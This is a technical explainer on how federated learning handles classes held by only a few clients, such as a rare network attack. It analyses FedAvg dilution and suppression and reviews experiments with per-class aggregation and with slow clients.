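# New classes that appear first on a few clients in federated learning

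## How a new class enters a shared model, and what can go wrong

In federated learning, many parties train one machine-learning model together without sharing their data. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals, banks or network sensors. A central server sends them the current model, each client trains it on its own data, and the server merges the results into a new shared (or global) model.

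Much of the work on federated learning concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, or classes. In practice the list seldom stays fixed, because new diseases and network attacks, for example, continue to appear. For some time, only a few clients have examples of a new class. The shared model should learn to recognise that class for every client without getting worse at the existing ones, even though the server has no access to the clients' data.

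### Training without pooling the data

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. What people type and photograph on their phones is good training data for keyboard and photo apps, but it includes passwords and private messages, and there is a lot of it. They therefore proposed leaving the data on the phone and uploading only an update to the model. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) add in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that confidentiality or the law may forbid companies and hospitals to share records at all.

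Keeping data local does not by itself make it private. McMahan and colleagues point out that, for some simple text models, the update reveals exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates. However, the server then cannot identify which client has introduced a new class.

Training runs in rounds. As Avent and colleagues describe it, the server picks some of the available clients, sends them the current model, waits while each trains it locally, combines the results, and updates the shared model. On phones, a typical training run takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, each with 50 to 5,000 devices from a population of at least a million. Federations of organisations usually have only 2 to 100 clients, nearly all of which are always available.

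The standard rule for the combining step is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w$ is the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up), $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that client $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ has, and $n$ is the total number of examples across these clients. Each parameter of the new shared model is a weighted average of the clients' values for it. If three clients with 100, 100 and 200 examples return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for a parameter, the server sets it to 0.55.

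In their original experiments, McMahan and colleagues assume a fixed set of clients, each with a fixed dataset. They list data that change over time among the practical issues they set aside. *Federated Continual Learning* (Hamedi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2025) still describes static data as the normal assumption of federated learning, and surveys attempts to drop it.

Suppose 1,000 sites train a shared classifier that sorts network traffic into 20 classes, one for ordinary traffic and 19 for kinds of attack. Then a new kind of attack reaches ten of the sites. These ten are the holders of the new class, and the other 990 have never encountered it.

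### What counts as a new class

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives a definition that carries over well. A class $y$ has newly appeared between times $t$ and $u$ if it had no chance of occurring at $t$, $P_t(Y=y)=0$, and has some chance at $u$, $P_u(Y=y)>0$. In the paper's example, a system predicts which option a visitor will click on a web page, and the page gains an option. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) gives the examples of new intrusions, and of new physical activities that a wearable device has to recognise.

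A class is new to a federation only if its probability is zero at every client at first and later positive at the holders. In an example from Avent and colleagues, few clients have pictures of kangaroos, because kangaroos live only in Australia and in zoos. Those clients have had the pictures from the start, so the class is rare but not new. The model has had an output for it since the first round, and the holders have trained that output throughout. An emerging class has to be added to a model that has already settled without it. Experiments often test the kangaroo case because researchers can create it by splitting an existing dataset by label, but a good result there may not carry over to emerging classes.

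Three other changes look similar from a distance.

- The inputs may change. A site replaces its routers, and the same ordinary traffic now produces different measurements. The usual name is covariate shift.
- The frequencies of the classes may change. A known attack becomes three times as common, or, in the example of *Shift Happens* (2025), a disease becomes more prevalent in one region or season. This is label shift.
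- The meaning of a label may change. A company forbids a kind of remote connection that it used to allow, so that identical traffic moves from "ordinary" to "intrusion". This is concept shift.

Terms for changes in data are used inconsistently. For example, Avent and colleagues use "prior probability shift" to mean a change in class frequencies, while Webb and colleagues list it as a name for a change in how labels depend on inputs. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (2026) more usefully distinguishes *shift*, a difference between clients, from *drift*, a change over time within one client. The new attack causes drift in the data of the ten clients that have it and, from then on, a shift between those clients and the rest.

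An emerging class can trigger a detector for any of the three changes above, because its inputs look unfamiliar, its frequency has risen from zero, and traffic that would once have passed as ordinary now carries another label. It differs from those changes in that the model has no output for the correct class. It also needs a different response. According to *FedDAA* (2025), many federated methods for drift concentrate on changes in meaning, and so discard historical data even when only the inputs or the frequencies have changed. Discarding that data would be a serious mistake when a new attack appears, because the old examples of the other 20 classes are still valid.

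Whether something is a new class depends on the list of labels. Webb and colleagues describe a new form of fraud that appears in financial records where "fraud" is already a single class, and they treat it as a change within that class. Likewise, if the 1,000 sites used only the labels "attack" and "ordinary", the new attack would change what attacks look like without changing the list of labels.

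### From first sighting to shared class

*Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) describes a cycle in which a model rejects unfamiliar inputs, discovers new concepts among them, learns those concepts, and integrates them with what it learned before. *OpenHAIV* (2025) observes that researchers have typically worked on these abilities one at a time. Federated learning needs a further step because several clients may discover the same class separately.

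1. *Notice the class.* A classifier scores each class on its list and picks the highest, so the new attack comes out under an old name, quite possibly "ordinary traffic". Something has to flag that it fits none of them. Nobody gives notice, either. In the setting of *Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning* (2026), the number of new tasks and their arrival times are unknown in advance, and clients that hold nothing except new data may join midway.
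2. *Name it.* Somebody has to decide that a set of odd connections belongs together and give it a label. On a phone the user's behaviour often supplies labels for free, since the next word typed is the right answer for a model that predicts words. With an attack, an analyst usually has to look.
3. *Match it across clients.* Two sites may give one attack two names, or file two different attacks under "class 21". In the latter case the server will average parameters that have nothing to do with each other.
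4. *Add an output row.* The last layer of a typical classifier has one row of weights per class, and the row produces that class's score. It can be tiny. *Differentially Private Federated Class-Incremental Learning for EEG Mental State Classification* (2026) uses a network of 23,909 parameters to classify brain recordings, and its last layer has 325 of them, which comes to 65 for each of five classes. All 1,000 sites need the new row, including the 990 with nothing to train it on.
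5. *Train it.* The holders' examples have to shape the row, and often also the backbone, the part of the network that turns an input into the features on which the row operates.
6. *Keep the old classes.* The model must still recognise the other 20 afterwards.

Starting values matter when the server adds a row. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate small samples and averaged their parameters. The average performed better than either classifier when both had started from the same values, but badly when they had started from different random values. This suggests the server should issue the new row itself, with the same initial values for everyone, instead of letting each holder make its own.

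Experiments often skip the early steps. *When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026) has an unusually careful set-up, in which clients encounter classes in different orders and few clients have data for some classes. It still starts from correct labels and guarantees that at least one client has data for each class it tests.

### Lost in the average

Now let the ten sites train. The server does not hear from them every round. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) describes the drawing of a random subset of clients as the de facto design of modern systems. Say the server draws 50 of the 1,000. The chance that all ten holders stay out is

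$$\binom{990}{50} \Big/ \binom{1000}{50} \approx 0.597$$

so in about 60% of rounds the shared model learns nothing about the new attack. In another 32% exactly one holder takes part. If all clients count equally, its model then makes up one fiftieth of the average, or 2%.

The same calculation for other federations gives the following.

| Holders and clients | Drawn per round | Rounds without a holder | Weight of one holder that takes part |
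|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 2% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 2% |
| 10 of 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 95% | 0.02% |
| 1 of 100 | all | none | 1% |

Even a large draw of clients can miss a new class if few clients hold it. *FLUX* (2025) reports that whole kinds of data could go missing when only about four clients took part, and argues that at scale a server can reasonably expect to draw more clients than there are kinds of data. But the illustration has just two kinds of client, with and without the attack, and a draw of 50 still misses one of them most of the time. In the test that made FedAvg's reputation for coping with uneven data, each class was much more common. McMahan and colleagues gave most of 100 clients examples of only two digits each, and FedAvg still learned all ten digits. However, roughly 20 of the 100 clients held each digit from the start, so a draw of ten missed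 any given digit in only about one round in ten.

Suppose a parameter has to rise from 0 to 1 before the model recognises the attack. A holder with a weight of 2% moves it all the way to 1 in local training, and every other client returns it unchanged. A round with one holder then closes 2% of the remaining gap. On average, half a holder takes part per round, so the expected gap shrinks by 1% a round. The parameter gets halfway in about 69 rounds and 90% of the way in about 229. This dilution by itself only delays the class. A few hundred rounds is a long time during an attack, but well within the length of an ordinary training run on phones.

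The real situation is usually worse than this calculation suggests. FedAvg weights clients by their data, so a holder with 200 examples among 49 participants with 2,000 each has a weight of 0.2%. If battery or network trouble made each holder half as likely to take part, the share of empty rounds would rise from 60% to about 78%. Slow holders may also miss the deadline even when the server selects them. The other clients change the parameter too, because training without examples of the attack pushes its score down, an effect known as suppression. A server that screens for poisoning, the deliberate corruption of updates, may also reject the holder's model because it differs from the others. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning with New Knowledge*, found that all the related work they surveyed assumed honest participants, which rules out this last problem.

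### Learned at the old classes' expense

To strengthen the new class's effect on the shared model, the server could include the clients that have it in every round, give their updates more weight, or let them train for longer before averaging. Each of these helps the model learn the new class but risks making it worse at the old ones.

During an outbreak, a holder's recent data may consist mostly of the new attack. Local training favors any change that raises the new class's score on those data, including changes to the backbone that the other 20 classes depend on. If the ten sites have no examples of attack 7, for instance, their training does nothing to prevent a change that ruins the model's performance on it. At a weight of 2%, the damage is small and the 49 other participants repair much of it, but at 50% they may not. This loss of accuracy on old classes after training on new ones is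 called forgetting. In the main experiment of *Differentially Private Federated Class-Incremental Learning for EEG Mental State Classification*, where the classes of brain state arrive in sequence, each class scored best immediately after it was introduced and never returned to that level.

*Fisher-Routed Mixture of Experts for Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes the usual dilemma between stability and plasticity, in which the shared model has to retain what it has learned while adapting to classes that reach different clients at different times. A frozen model is perfectly stable but never learns a new class. Retraining from scratch is the opposite extreme. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) tests it with models that predict through human-readable concepts, in federations where new clients bring concepts the model lacks. Retraining erased what earlier clients had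 contributed, and the model recovered slowly. Updating only the affected modules, which held 8% to 61% of the parameters depending on the setting, reached a lower error sooner.

The two failures can also make each other worse. Many systems protect old classes by replay, which means retraining the model on stored or artificial examples of them. *When Generator Replay Degrades* argues that a class with too little supervision at the start yields poor artificial examples, and that every later replay repeats the error. A class that averaging nearly erased is therefore likely to be among the first that the model forgets.

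Not everyone agrees that a model should preserve old classes. *Federated Learning with Dynamic Client Arrival and Departure* (Chang, Han and colleagues, 2024) aims for a model that serves the clients currently taking part. If the only client with some class leaves, the model no longer has to recognise that class. By this standard, a method built to prevent forgetting did much worse than the paper's own method. The aim is sensible for a service whose users come and go, but it seems wrong for network defence, because attacks come back. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) uses the term "recurring class" for a class that a system drops to save memory and later encounters again.

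### Why overall accuracy hides the failure

Suppose that the new attack makes up 1% of all traffic, and compare two models.

| | Model that ignores the attack | Model that learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the new attack | 0% | 90% |
| Accuracy on old traffic | 95% | 92% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.1% | 92.0% |

The model that fails to detect the attack scores higher on overall accuracy. *A Survey on Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that this kind of measure steers training towards the large classes, although the small ones are often those that matter. For example, a wearable heart monitor records normal rhythms nearly all the time, but its purpose is to detect abnormal ones. Weighting every class equally helps only a little, because with 21 classes, failing completely on one lowers the score by less than five percentage points.

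So the new class needs its own score. For this reason, *When Generator Replay Degrades* reports "current-task accuracy", the accuracy on the group of classes a client is currently encountering. But a model that labels everything as the new attack scores 100% on this measure, so false alarms have to count as well. If the better model in the table mislabels just 1% of old traffic as the new attack, more than half of its alarms for that attack are false. Its F1 for the new attack would then be about 0.62. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of attacks caught). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes.

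The common measure for the old classes is forgetting, which is the best accuracy the model ever reached on a group of classes minus its accuracy at the end. Papers average this over the groups differently, which can mislead. *When Generator Replay Degrades* leaves out the last group, because no later training could have damaged it. *HERO* (2026), a benchmark library, includes it as a zero. If one group of old classes is followed by one new class, a ten-point loss on the old classes is therefore reported as ten by the first formula and five by the second. Under both formulas, a new class that stays at 0% throughout adds no forgetting, so a low figure may mean only that the new class was lost when the clients' models were averaged.

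The federation shares the class for the benefit of the 990 sites that don't have the attack. If every site runs the identical global model and the attack looks the same everywhere, these sites will be as accurate on it as the ten that have it. Their accuracy will differ if sites adapt the model to their own data, or if the same attack produces different measurements on different equipment. The usual averages are a poor measure of this. In *When Generator Replay Degrades*, each client's score covers only the groups of classes it has already met, so a site that has not yet seen the attack is not scored on it. *HERO* also reports the mean accuracy of the worst-off 10% of clients, which reveals neglected sites but does not show whether a new class is the cause. A researcher running a simulation has all the data on one machine and can test any client on any class. In a live federation, the 990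 sites have no examples to test with, and the ten that do are not supposed to share them.

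## An attack class held by one sensor

Averaging can erase a rare class as well as delay it. In *Class-Competence Aggregation*, Datta and Imtiaz (2026) describe a small federation in which FedAvg lost one kind of attack completely, although one client had almost 1,900 examples of it and took part in every round. The attack was present from the first round, so the experiment tests a class that few clients hold rather than one that emerges later. This makes the effect of averaging alone easier to see, because nobody has to notice the attack, name it or add a row for it.

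### Five sensors

CIC-DDoS2019 is a public dataset of staged denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. Datta and Imtiaz use its ordinary ("benign") traffic and four of its attacks. In an LDAP attack, the attacker sends requests to directory servers under the victim's address, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. MSSQL attacks misuse database servers in the same way, while Syn and UDP attacks flood the target directly. For four of the five clients, most or all of the attack traffic is of one type. The fifth gets leftover Syn and UDP traffic.

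| Client | Benign | LDAP | MSSQL | Syn | UDP | FedAvg weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDAP | 4,585 | 1,884 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.8% |
| MSSQL | 2,574 | 22 | 8,378 | 0 | 0 | 18.3% |
| Syn | 5,765 | 0 | 0 | 9,234 | 0 | 25.0% |
| UDP | 2,391 | 0 | 122 | 0 | 12,486 | 25.0% |
| Mixed | 3,748 | 0 | 0 | 5,538 | 3,298 | 21.0% |

The LDAP client has 98.8% of the LDAP examples but only 10.8% of the weight in the average. The other 22 examples are at the MSSQL client, so strictly speaking the class has a coverage of two clients.

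Every client has both benign traffic and some attack traffic, so the federated model did very well when the only labels were "attack" and "benign". Its macro F1 was 99.56%, 0.28 points below that of a model trained on all the data in one place. It did worse when it had to identify the type of attack.

### Why the other clients push the class down

For an input with features $h$, the output row for class $c$ produces the score $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the correct class $y$ has a low probability:

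$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to a score is simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \mathbf{1}[y=c]$$

The last term is 1 if $c$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the row to

$$w_c \leftarrow w_c - \eta\,(p_c - \mathbf{1}[y=c])\,h$$

On an LDAP example the bracket is negative, so the step raises the LDAP score. On any other example the bracket equals $p_c$, so the step lowers the score in proportion to the probability the model gives LDAP. Every step on a client with no LDAP examples therefore lowers the LDAP score.

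These steps also affect inputs that are not in the client's data. If the backbone stays fixed, a step on an ordinary example with features $h$ changes the LDAP score of another input, with features $h'$, by $-\eta\,p_c\,(h \cdot h' + 1)$. In many networks, including the smaller of the two that Datta and Imtiaz use, the features are never negative. The bracket is then at least 1, so every such step lowers the LDAP score of every input, including real LDAP attacks.

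Lowering the LDAP row somewhat is useful, because it should not respond to Syn traffic. When all the data are in one place, LDAP examples soon push the row back up if it falls too far, but a client without LDAP examples has nothing to push it back up.

*As an illustration*, suppose a round of local training at the LDAP client raises the score of real LDAP traffic by 1, and the other four clients lower it by $r$ on average. With the weights above, the score in the shared model changes by

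$$0.108 \times 1 - 0.892 \times r$$

This is zero at $r \approx 0.12$, so the others cancel the holder's increase once they push the score down about 12% as hard as the holder pushes it up. If they push 20% as hard, the score falls by 0.07 even though the holder raised it by 1.

The LDAP F1 under FedAvg was zero in all 30 rounds of the experiment. Dilution alone would have had a much milder effect. If, as in the earlier calculation, the holder moved a parameter all the way to its target in each round and the others returned it unchanged, a weight of 10.8% would bring the shared parameter about 97% of the way there after 30 rounds.

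With plain gradient descent, suppression lowers $p_c$, which weakens the suppression. Datta and Imtiaz trained with Adam, a common variant that rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. With Adam, a small but steady gradient can still move the row a long way, which may partly explain why the class disappeared altogether.

Their experiments do not measure suppression separately from dilution, because their proposed remedy removes both. A direct test would have clients without LDAP examples return the LDAP row unchanged while the server averages as usual.

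### A separate average for each output row

Class-Competence Aggregation, or CCA, gives each client a different weight for each class. It works as follows.

1. Each client sets aside 15% of its data for validation. After local training, it computes its own model's F1 for each class on those data. If it has no validation examples of a class, the F1 is zero by convention.
2. To reduce noise, CCA mixes the new F1 with earlier ones: $\tilde f_{i,c,t} = 0.7\, f_{i,c,t} + 0.3\, \tilde f_{i,c,t-1}$, starting from zero.
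3. The server divides each client's smoothed F1 by the total for that class, $a_{i,c} = \tilde f_{i,c,t} / \sum_j \tilde f_{j,c,t}$. If all clients are at zero, they get equal weights.
4. The server averages the output row for class $c$, including its bias, with these weights: $w_c = \sum_i a_{i,c}\, w_c^{i}$. For the backbone it uses ordinary FedAvg.

The LDAP client therefore supplies nearly the whole LDAP row. All five clients recognise benign traffic well, so each supplies about a fifth of the benign row. Each client's share depends only on its F1 relative to the others', so a client with an F1 of 0.05 supplies the entire row if the others all score zero.

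CCA needs a client that has already learned the class locally, and two further measures help with this. Clients train for longer when the shared model fits their data badly, so the LDAP and MSSQL clients make 7 to 10 passes over their data per round and the high-volume clients make 1 to 3. The loss function also gives rare classes more weight, so an LDAP example counts about ten times as much as a benign one. To stabilise training, the full method adds a FedProx penalty that keeps local models close to the shared one, a learning rate that falls over time, and a rule that keeps the best model so far instead of the last.

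### What the method recovered

Datta and Imtiaz ran each federated method with three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Their main model is a neural network with 1,290,629 parameters, of which 325 are in the output layer. The table gives F1 in percent, with standard deviations for LDAP.

| Method | LDAP | MSSQL | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.02 | 53.16 |
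| FedProx | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 20.12 | 58.90 |
| FedNova | 28.84 ± 40.79 | 14.24 | 63.94 |
| FedDWC | 66.39 ± 23.45 | 29.39 | 58.09 |
| Longer training and class weights, no CCA | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 70.74 | 71.46 |
| The same with CCA | 84.83 ± 1.65 | 86.36 | 91.46 |
| Full method | 86.69 ± 0.81 | 83.84 | 91.64 |
| Centralised model | 86.66 | 94.09 | 95.69 |

The rows with and without CCA are the most informative because they differ only in how the server averages those 325 parameters. Adding CCA raises the LDAP F1 from 0 to 84.83. The stabilisers then bring it level with the centralised model. LDAP is the hardest of the five classes even for that model, which has all the data.

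MSSQL remains ten points short. One possible reason is that the LDAP client has no MSSQL traffic, so it can't train its LDAP row to score MSSQL attacks low, and its validation data can't show when the row scores them too high. CCA takes the row almost entirely from this client and discards what the row could have learned from the MSSQL client's data. The effect on LDAP must have been small, since false alarms would have reduced its F1 too.

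With FedProx, the model detected nearly all of the LDAP attacks but labelled them as other attacks, so its F1 for LDAP was zero. Its F1 for benign traffic was 99.91%, which, given the make-up of the test data, means that it passed at most about 6% of LDAP traffic as benign. The wrong label still matters to whoever has to block the attack, but missing the attack would be a good deal worse.

### One weight for the whole client

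FedNova and FedDWC also change the average, but each gives a client a single weight for its entire model. FedNova corrects for clients that take different numbers of training steps. In this federation the small clients take fewer steps, so the correction should raise the LDAP client's influence from 11% to about 21%, level with each of the other clients. To cancel its update, the other clients would then need to push in the opposite direction about 25% as hard as it does.

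*Dynamic weight clustered federated learning for IoT DDoS attack detection* (Beshah, Abebe and Melaku, 2025) introduced FedDWC, which groups clients with similar models and adjusts their weights according to accuracy. Under the rule given in *Privacy Preserved Online DDoS Attack Detection Frameworks for IoT Systems* (Beshah, 2025), all clients start with the same weight. A client's weight grows by a fixed fraction when its accuracy is higher than the federation's accuracy in the previous round, and shrinks by the same fraction when it is lower.

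Datta and Imtiaz argue that this makes matters worse for LDAP, because overall accuracy favours clients with a lot of data. Their results for the main model don't support this, since FedDWC recovered LDAP better than any other method except CCA. It probably did so because the LDAP client starts with a fifth of the weight and 71% of its traffic is benign, which is easy to classify. However, the F1 for Syn fell to 39.84, with a standard deviation of 42.64. On the small model, FedDWC's F1 for LDAP was only 0.37.

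There is better evidence for whole-client weights in work by Sun, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *FedMADE*. They used traffic from 63 internet-connected devices, of which only three had been victims of web-based attacks and five of brute-force attacks. Here too, the rare classes were present from the start. The server keeps ten examples of every class and runs each client's model on them. For each true class it records the average probabilities that the model assigns, which gives a matrix $P$. A perfect model would produce the identity matrix $I$, with probability 1 for the correct class each time. The server groups clients with similar matrices and looks for weights $\alpha_k \geq 0$ that minimise

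$$\Big\lVert \sum_k \alpha_k P_k - I \Big\rVert$$

When all devices took part, accuracy on web-based attacks reached 58.5% with one network and 69.5% with another. FedAvg and two other methods never got above 13.8% on either rare attack. When only half of the devices took part in each round, accuracy on web-based attacks dropped to zero in some rounds because the three devices that held examples of them were all absent. With 31 of 63 devices per round, all three should be absent about one time in eight. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by deploying the best model from any round.

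*Class-Competence Aggregation* doesn't compare CCA with FedMADE, so we don't know whether CCA would beat it. CCA does have one clear advantage for a new attack, because its server needs no examples. With FedMADE, someone would first have to give the server ten examples of an attack that only a few organisations have encountered.

### How far the result holds

Three runs is a small sample, especially when a method either recovers the class or loses it completely. FedNova's mean of 28.84 and standard deviation of 40.79 are possible only if two runs scored zero and one scored about 86.5. In that run, FedNova matched CCA on LDAP.

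Something similar happened with longer training and class weights but no CCA. An earlier run without a fixed seed had reached an LDAP F1 of 85.65%, but all three seeded runs then scored zero. Datta and Imtiaz rightly present this as a warning against drawing conclusions from single runs. But the earlier run also shows that the class can survive without CCA. If it survived in a quarter of such runs on average, three runs would still all score zero 42% of the time. The evidence that CCA makes recovery more reliable is stronger, because the class recovered in all three runs of every variant that included it.

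The researchers repeated the test on a second dataset, CICIDS2017, again with five clients. They first chose traffic from infected "bot" machines as a rare class, but even the centralised model reached an F1 of only 9.08% on that class, so they replaced it with a merged class of denial-of-service attacks. On the merged class, FedAvg scored 37.86%, 0% and 30.64% in the three runs, and the full method averaged 92.30%.

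In a further test on the same data, Datta and Imtiaz divided two of the attack classes between two holders each, which brought the federation to seven clients. The F1 for one of these classes, port scanning, rose from 0 under FedAvg to 45.16%. Macro F1 was 85.41%, slightly above the centralised model's 83.77%, and they conclude that two partial holders are no harder to combine than one. However, the federated model came out ahead only because the centralised model's score had fallen from 90.93% in the earlier test. The federated model is 5.5 points below that earlier score, about the same gap as with single holders.

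The best evidence that the output layer is only part of the problem comes from a much smaller network, with 7,237 parameters. On the first dataset, CCA without the stabilisers raised this network's LDAP F1 to only 54.22%, and adding the FedProx penalty raised it to 85.21%. On the second, the F1 for the merged denial-of-service class rose from 4.62% to only 12.76%. The F1 for one attack, guessing passwords on file servers, stayed at zero in every configuration, although the same network reached 57.46% with centralised training.

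Datta and Imtiaz suspect that averaging degrades the small network's features more. This is plausible, because CCA doesn't change how the backbone is averaged, and an output row can only use the features it receives. If the averaged features no longer separate the attack from other traffic, even the holder's own row won't help.

### Counting examples instead

Averaging each output row separately is an older idea than CCA. Zhuo and Li (2021), in *FedNS*, tested a version that weights each client's row by its number of examples of the class. Accuracy changed little, from 82.96% to 83.50% on one image dataset and from 65.86% to 65.57% on another. But every client in their test had at least one example of every class, so there was hardly any suppression to correct. They left the case where each client has different classes to future work, noting that it raises the harder question of how to compare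 models that have learned different things.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MLFCIL*, use the same weights for satellites that classify images of the ground. If $n_i^{(c)}$ is the number of examples of class $c$ that client $i$ has observed, its weight for that row is

$$\alpha_i^{(c)} = \frac{n_i^{(c)}}{\sum_j n_j^{(c)}}$$

A client with no examples has no influence on the row. The backbone is a plain average in which all clients count equally.

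In this experiment, 45 classes do arrive during training, in three groups of 15, and the five satellites train for five rounds on each group. Adding the per-class average to three other measures against forgetting raised final accuracy over all classes from 58.7% to 61.4%. The gain is modest, but this test was also much easier for FedAvg than the LDAP split. All satellites start each new group at the same time, and a random, uneven division spreads its classes among them, so the experiment does not isolate the case where one satellite holds a class. Zhang and colleagues also tried more uneven divisions, where their complete method did well, but they measured the per-class average separately only at the default setting.

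Counts and F1 scores can lead to very different weights. For example, the MSSQL client has 22 LDAP examples, of which about three would be in its validation data. If its model got two of those three right and raised no false alarms, its F1 would be 0.8, close to the LDAP client's typical score of about 0.86. CCA would then give the MSSQL client 48% of the LDAP row based on three examples, whereas counting would give it 1.2%. In practice, the MSSQL client's F1 seems to have stayed near zero, so the problem did not arise.

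Counts have the opposite weakness, since a client may have many examples of a class and still have learned it badly. *CRAD* (Bilbeisi, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of information. Its clients learn from one another's predictions instead of averaging parameters, but its weighting would also suit output rows. The weighting divides by the estimated variance of a client's accuracy on the class, which is large when the client has few validation examples. In the illustration, this formula would also give the MSSQL client a weight of about 1.2%.

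Researchers have tried other measures too. *Intrinsic Training Signals for Federated Learning Aggregation* (2025) weights each row by how widely the features of correctly classified examples vary, treating wide variation as a sign that the client has seen the full range of the class. *Choice Outweighs Effort* (2025) uses counts, then adjusts the rows to fit each class's prototype, which is its average feature vector. In *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026), the server probes the clients' models itself, so it does not depend on what the clients report. *Class-Competence Aggregation* does not compare CCA with any of these alternatives or with simple counting, so the large gain may come from averaging the rows separately, and F1 may add little.

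Reports of F1 or counts also reveal which client holds the attack class. In the LDAP experiment, anyone who could read the reports would have identified the holder within about ten rounds. Datta and Imtiaz warn that noise strong enough to hide the holder would also distort the weights. Secure aggregation might be a better solution, though they do not propose it. Each client could submit its smoothed F1 and its row multiplied by that F1, and the server would need only the two sums to compute the same average. This would not stop a hostile client from taking over a row with false reports.

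### If the attack arrived later

Datta and Imtiaz did not test a class that arrives during training, so what follows is inferred from their rule. Suppose LDAP attacks first reach one client in round 100, when the model has converged on the other four classes and the server has just added an LDAP row.

CCA should respond quickly once the holder's local model gets one LDAP validation example right. The holder's F1 is then above zero while every other client's is zero, so the holder receives the full weight for the row and the smoothing causes no delay. But the holder needs about seven examples before it can expect one in its validation data. Until then it reports an F1 of zero, and the server averages the row equally over all clients, most of which push it down.

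The full method would need to change so that the server resets the learning rate and the class weights when it adds the row. The learning rate falls by 5% per round, so by round 100 it would be about 160 times lower than at the start, and the new class would hardly train. The formula for the class weights divides by the number of examples of the class in the whole federation, which is zero for a class that nobody has encountered.

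The backbone is a bigger worry. In the experiment, LDAP examples helped train it from the first round. A backbone that converged without them may lack features that distinguish LDAP from MSSQL, and the holder's updates to add such features would get only their ordinary weight in the average. The small network's failures suggest that a good output row would not make up for the missing features.

All five clients also took part in every round. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites with ten holders and 50 participants per round, about 60% of rounds have no holder. If the server uses only the participants' scores, all the scores in those rounds are zero, so CCA falls back to equal weights and clients without the attack overwrite the row. The server could prevent this by leaving a row unchanged whenever no participant reports a nonzero score for it.

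If the attack stopped, the holder would run out of recent examples and report zero, like the other clients. But its smoothed score would shrink towards zero without reaching it, while the other clients' scores were exactly zero, so the holder would keep the full weight. Its training would then push the LDAP row down, and the server would copy the result to every client. To avoid this, the holder would have to keep some old LDAP examples for both training and validation.

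## Holders that report late

The LDAP client in the previous experiment reported in every round, which many holders can't do. An old phone, or a small clinic with a poor connection, may need several times as long as other clients to train a model and send it back. In *FedRAW*, Bajpai, Saxena and colleagues (2026) show that a class can almost vanish when its few holders are also slow, and they propose a remedy. Their experiments test classes that few clients hold, but not emerging ones, because every class is present from the start.

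### Training without waiting

In a synchronous round, the server waits for every client it has selected, so the slowest one determines how long the round takes. Large systems often avoid this by selecting more clients than they need and discarding the last to report. Hard, Girgis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning*, measured the effect with 3,400 simulated clients that classify handwritten characters. The digits 0 to 4 appeared only on 800 slow clients. FedAvg reached 70.8% accuracy on these digits when the server waited for everyone. When it selected 60 clients per round and used the first 50 to report, accuracy fell to 53.2%, but training took three days of simulated time instead of nine.

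Asynchronous training has no rounds. Each client trains at its own pace, and the server uses the updates that have arrived. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021) introduced FedBuff in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*. The server collects $K$ updates in a buffer (they recommend $K=10$), applies the average to the shared model and empties the buffer. Because the server needs only the total, secure aggregation can still hide the individual updates. FedFa, from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), instead keeps a sliding window of the last $K$ models. Each new model replaces the oldest, and the shared model becomes the plain average of the models in the window.

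Asynchronous training can help clients that report late. *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (2026) points out that many synchronous systems move on once about 80% of clients have responded, while an asynchronous server at least uses the late updates. In the digit experiment, FedBuff reached 82.0% on the slow clients' digits, although Hard and colleagues had tuned it for this measure and its results varied widely between runs.

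A client that is twice as fast also reports twice as often. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that this biases the shared model towards the fast clients' data, whether or not the server buffers updates. A class with only two slow holders is in a much weaker position than the slow digits, which nearly a quarter of all clients held.

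### From few holders to few, slow holders

Bajpai and colleagues trained FedFa with a window of ten on EMNIST Balanced, a dataset of handwritten characters in 47 classes. In their standard split over 30 clients, three classes are rare, with two holders each, and every other class has 20 holders. They compared three situations:

- With no rare classes and no differences in speed, training went normally.
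- With rare classes but equal speeds, accuracy on those classes was 16.9%.
- When the holders of the rare classes were also slow, it was 2.3%, and the model never recognised one of the three.

Overall accuracy stayed at 75–77%. The three classes make up 6.4% of the test images, so the drop in their accuracy from 16.9% to 2.3% lowers overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

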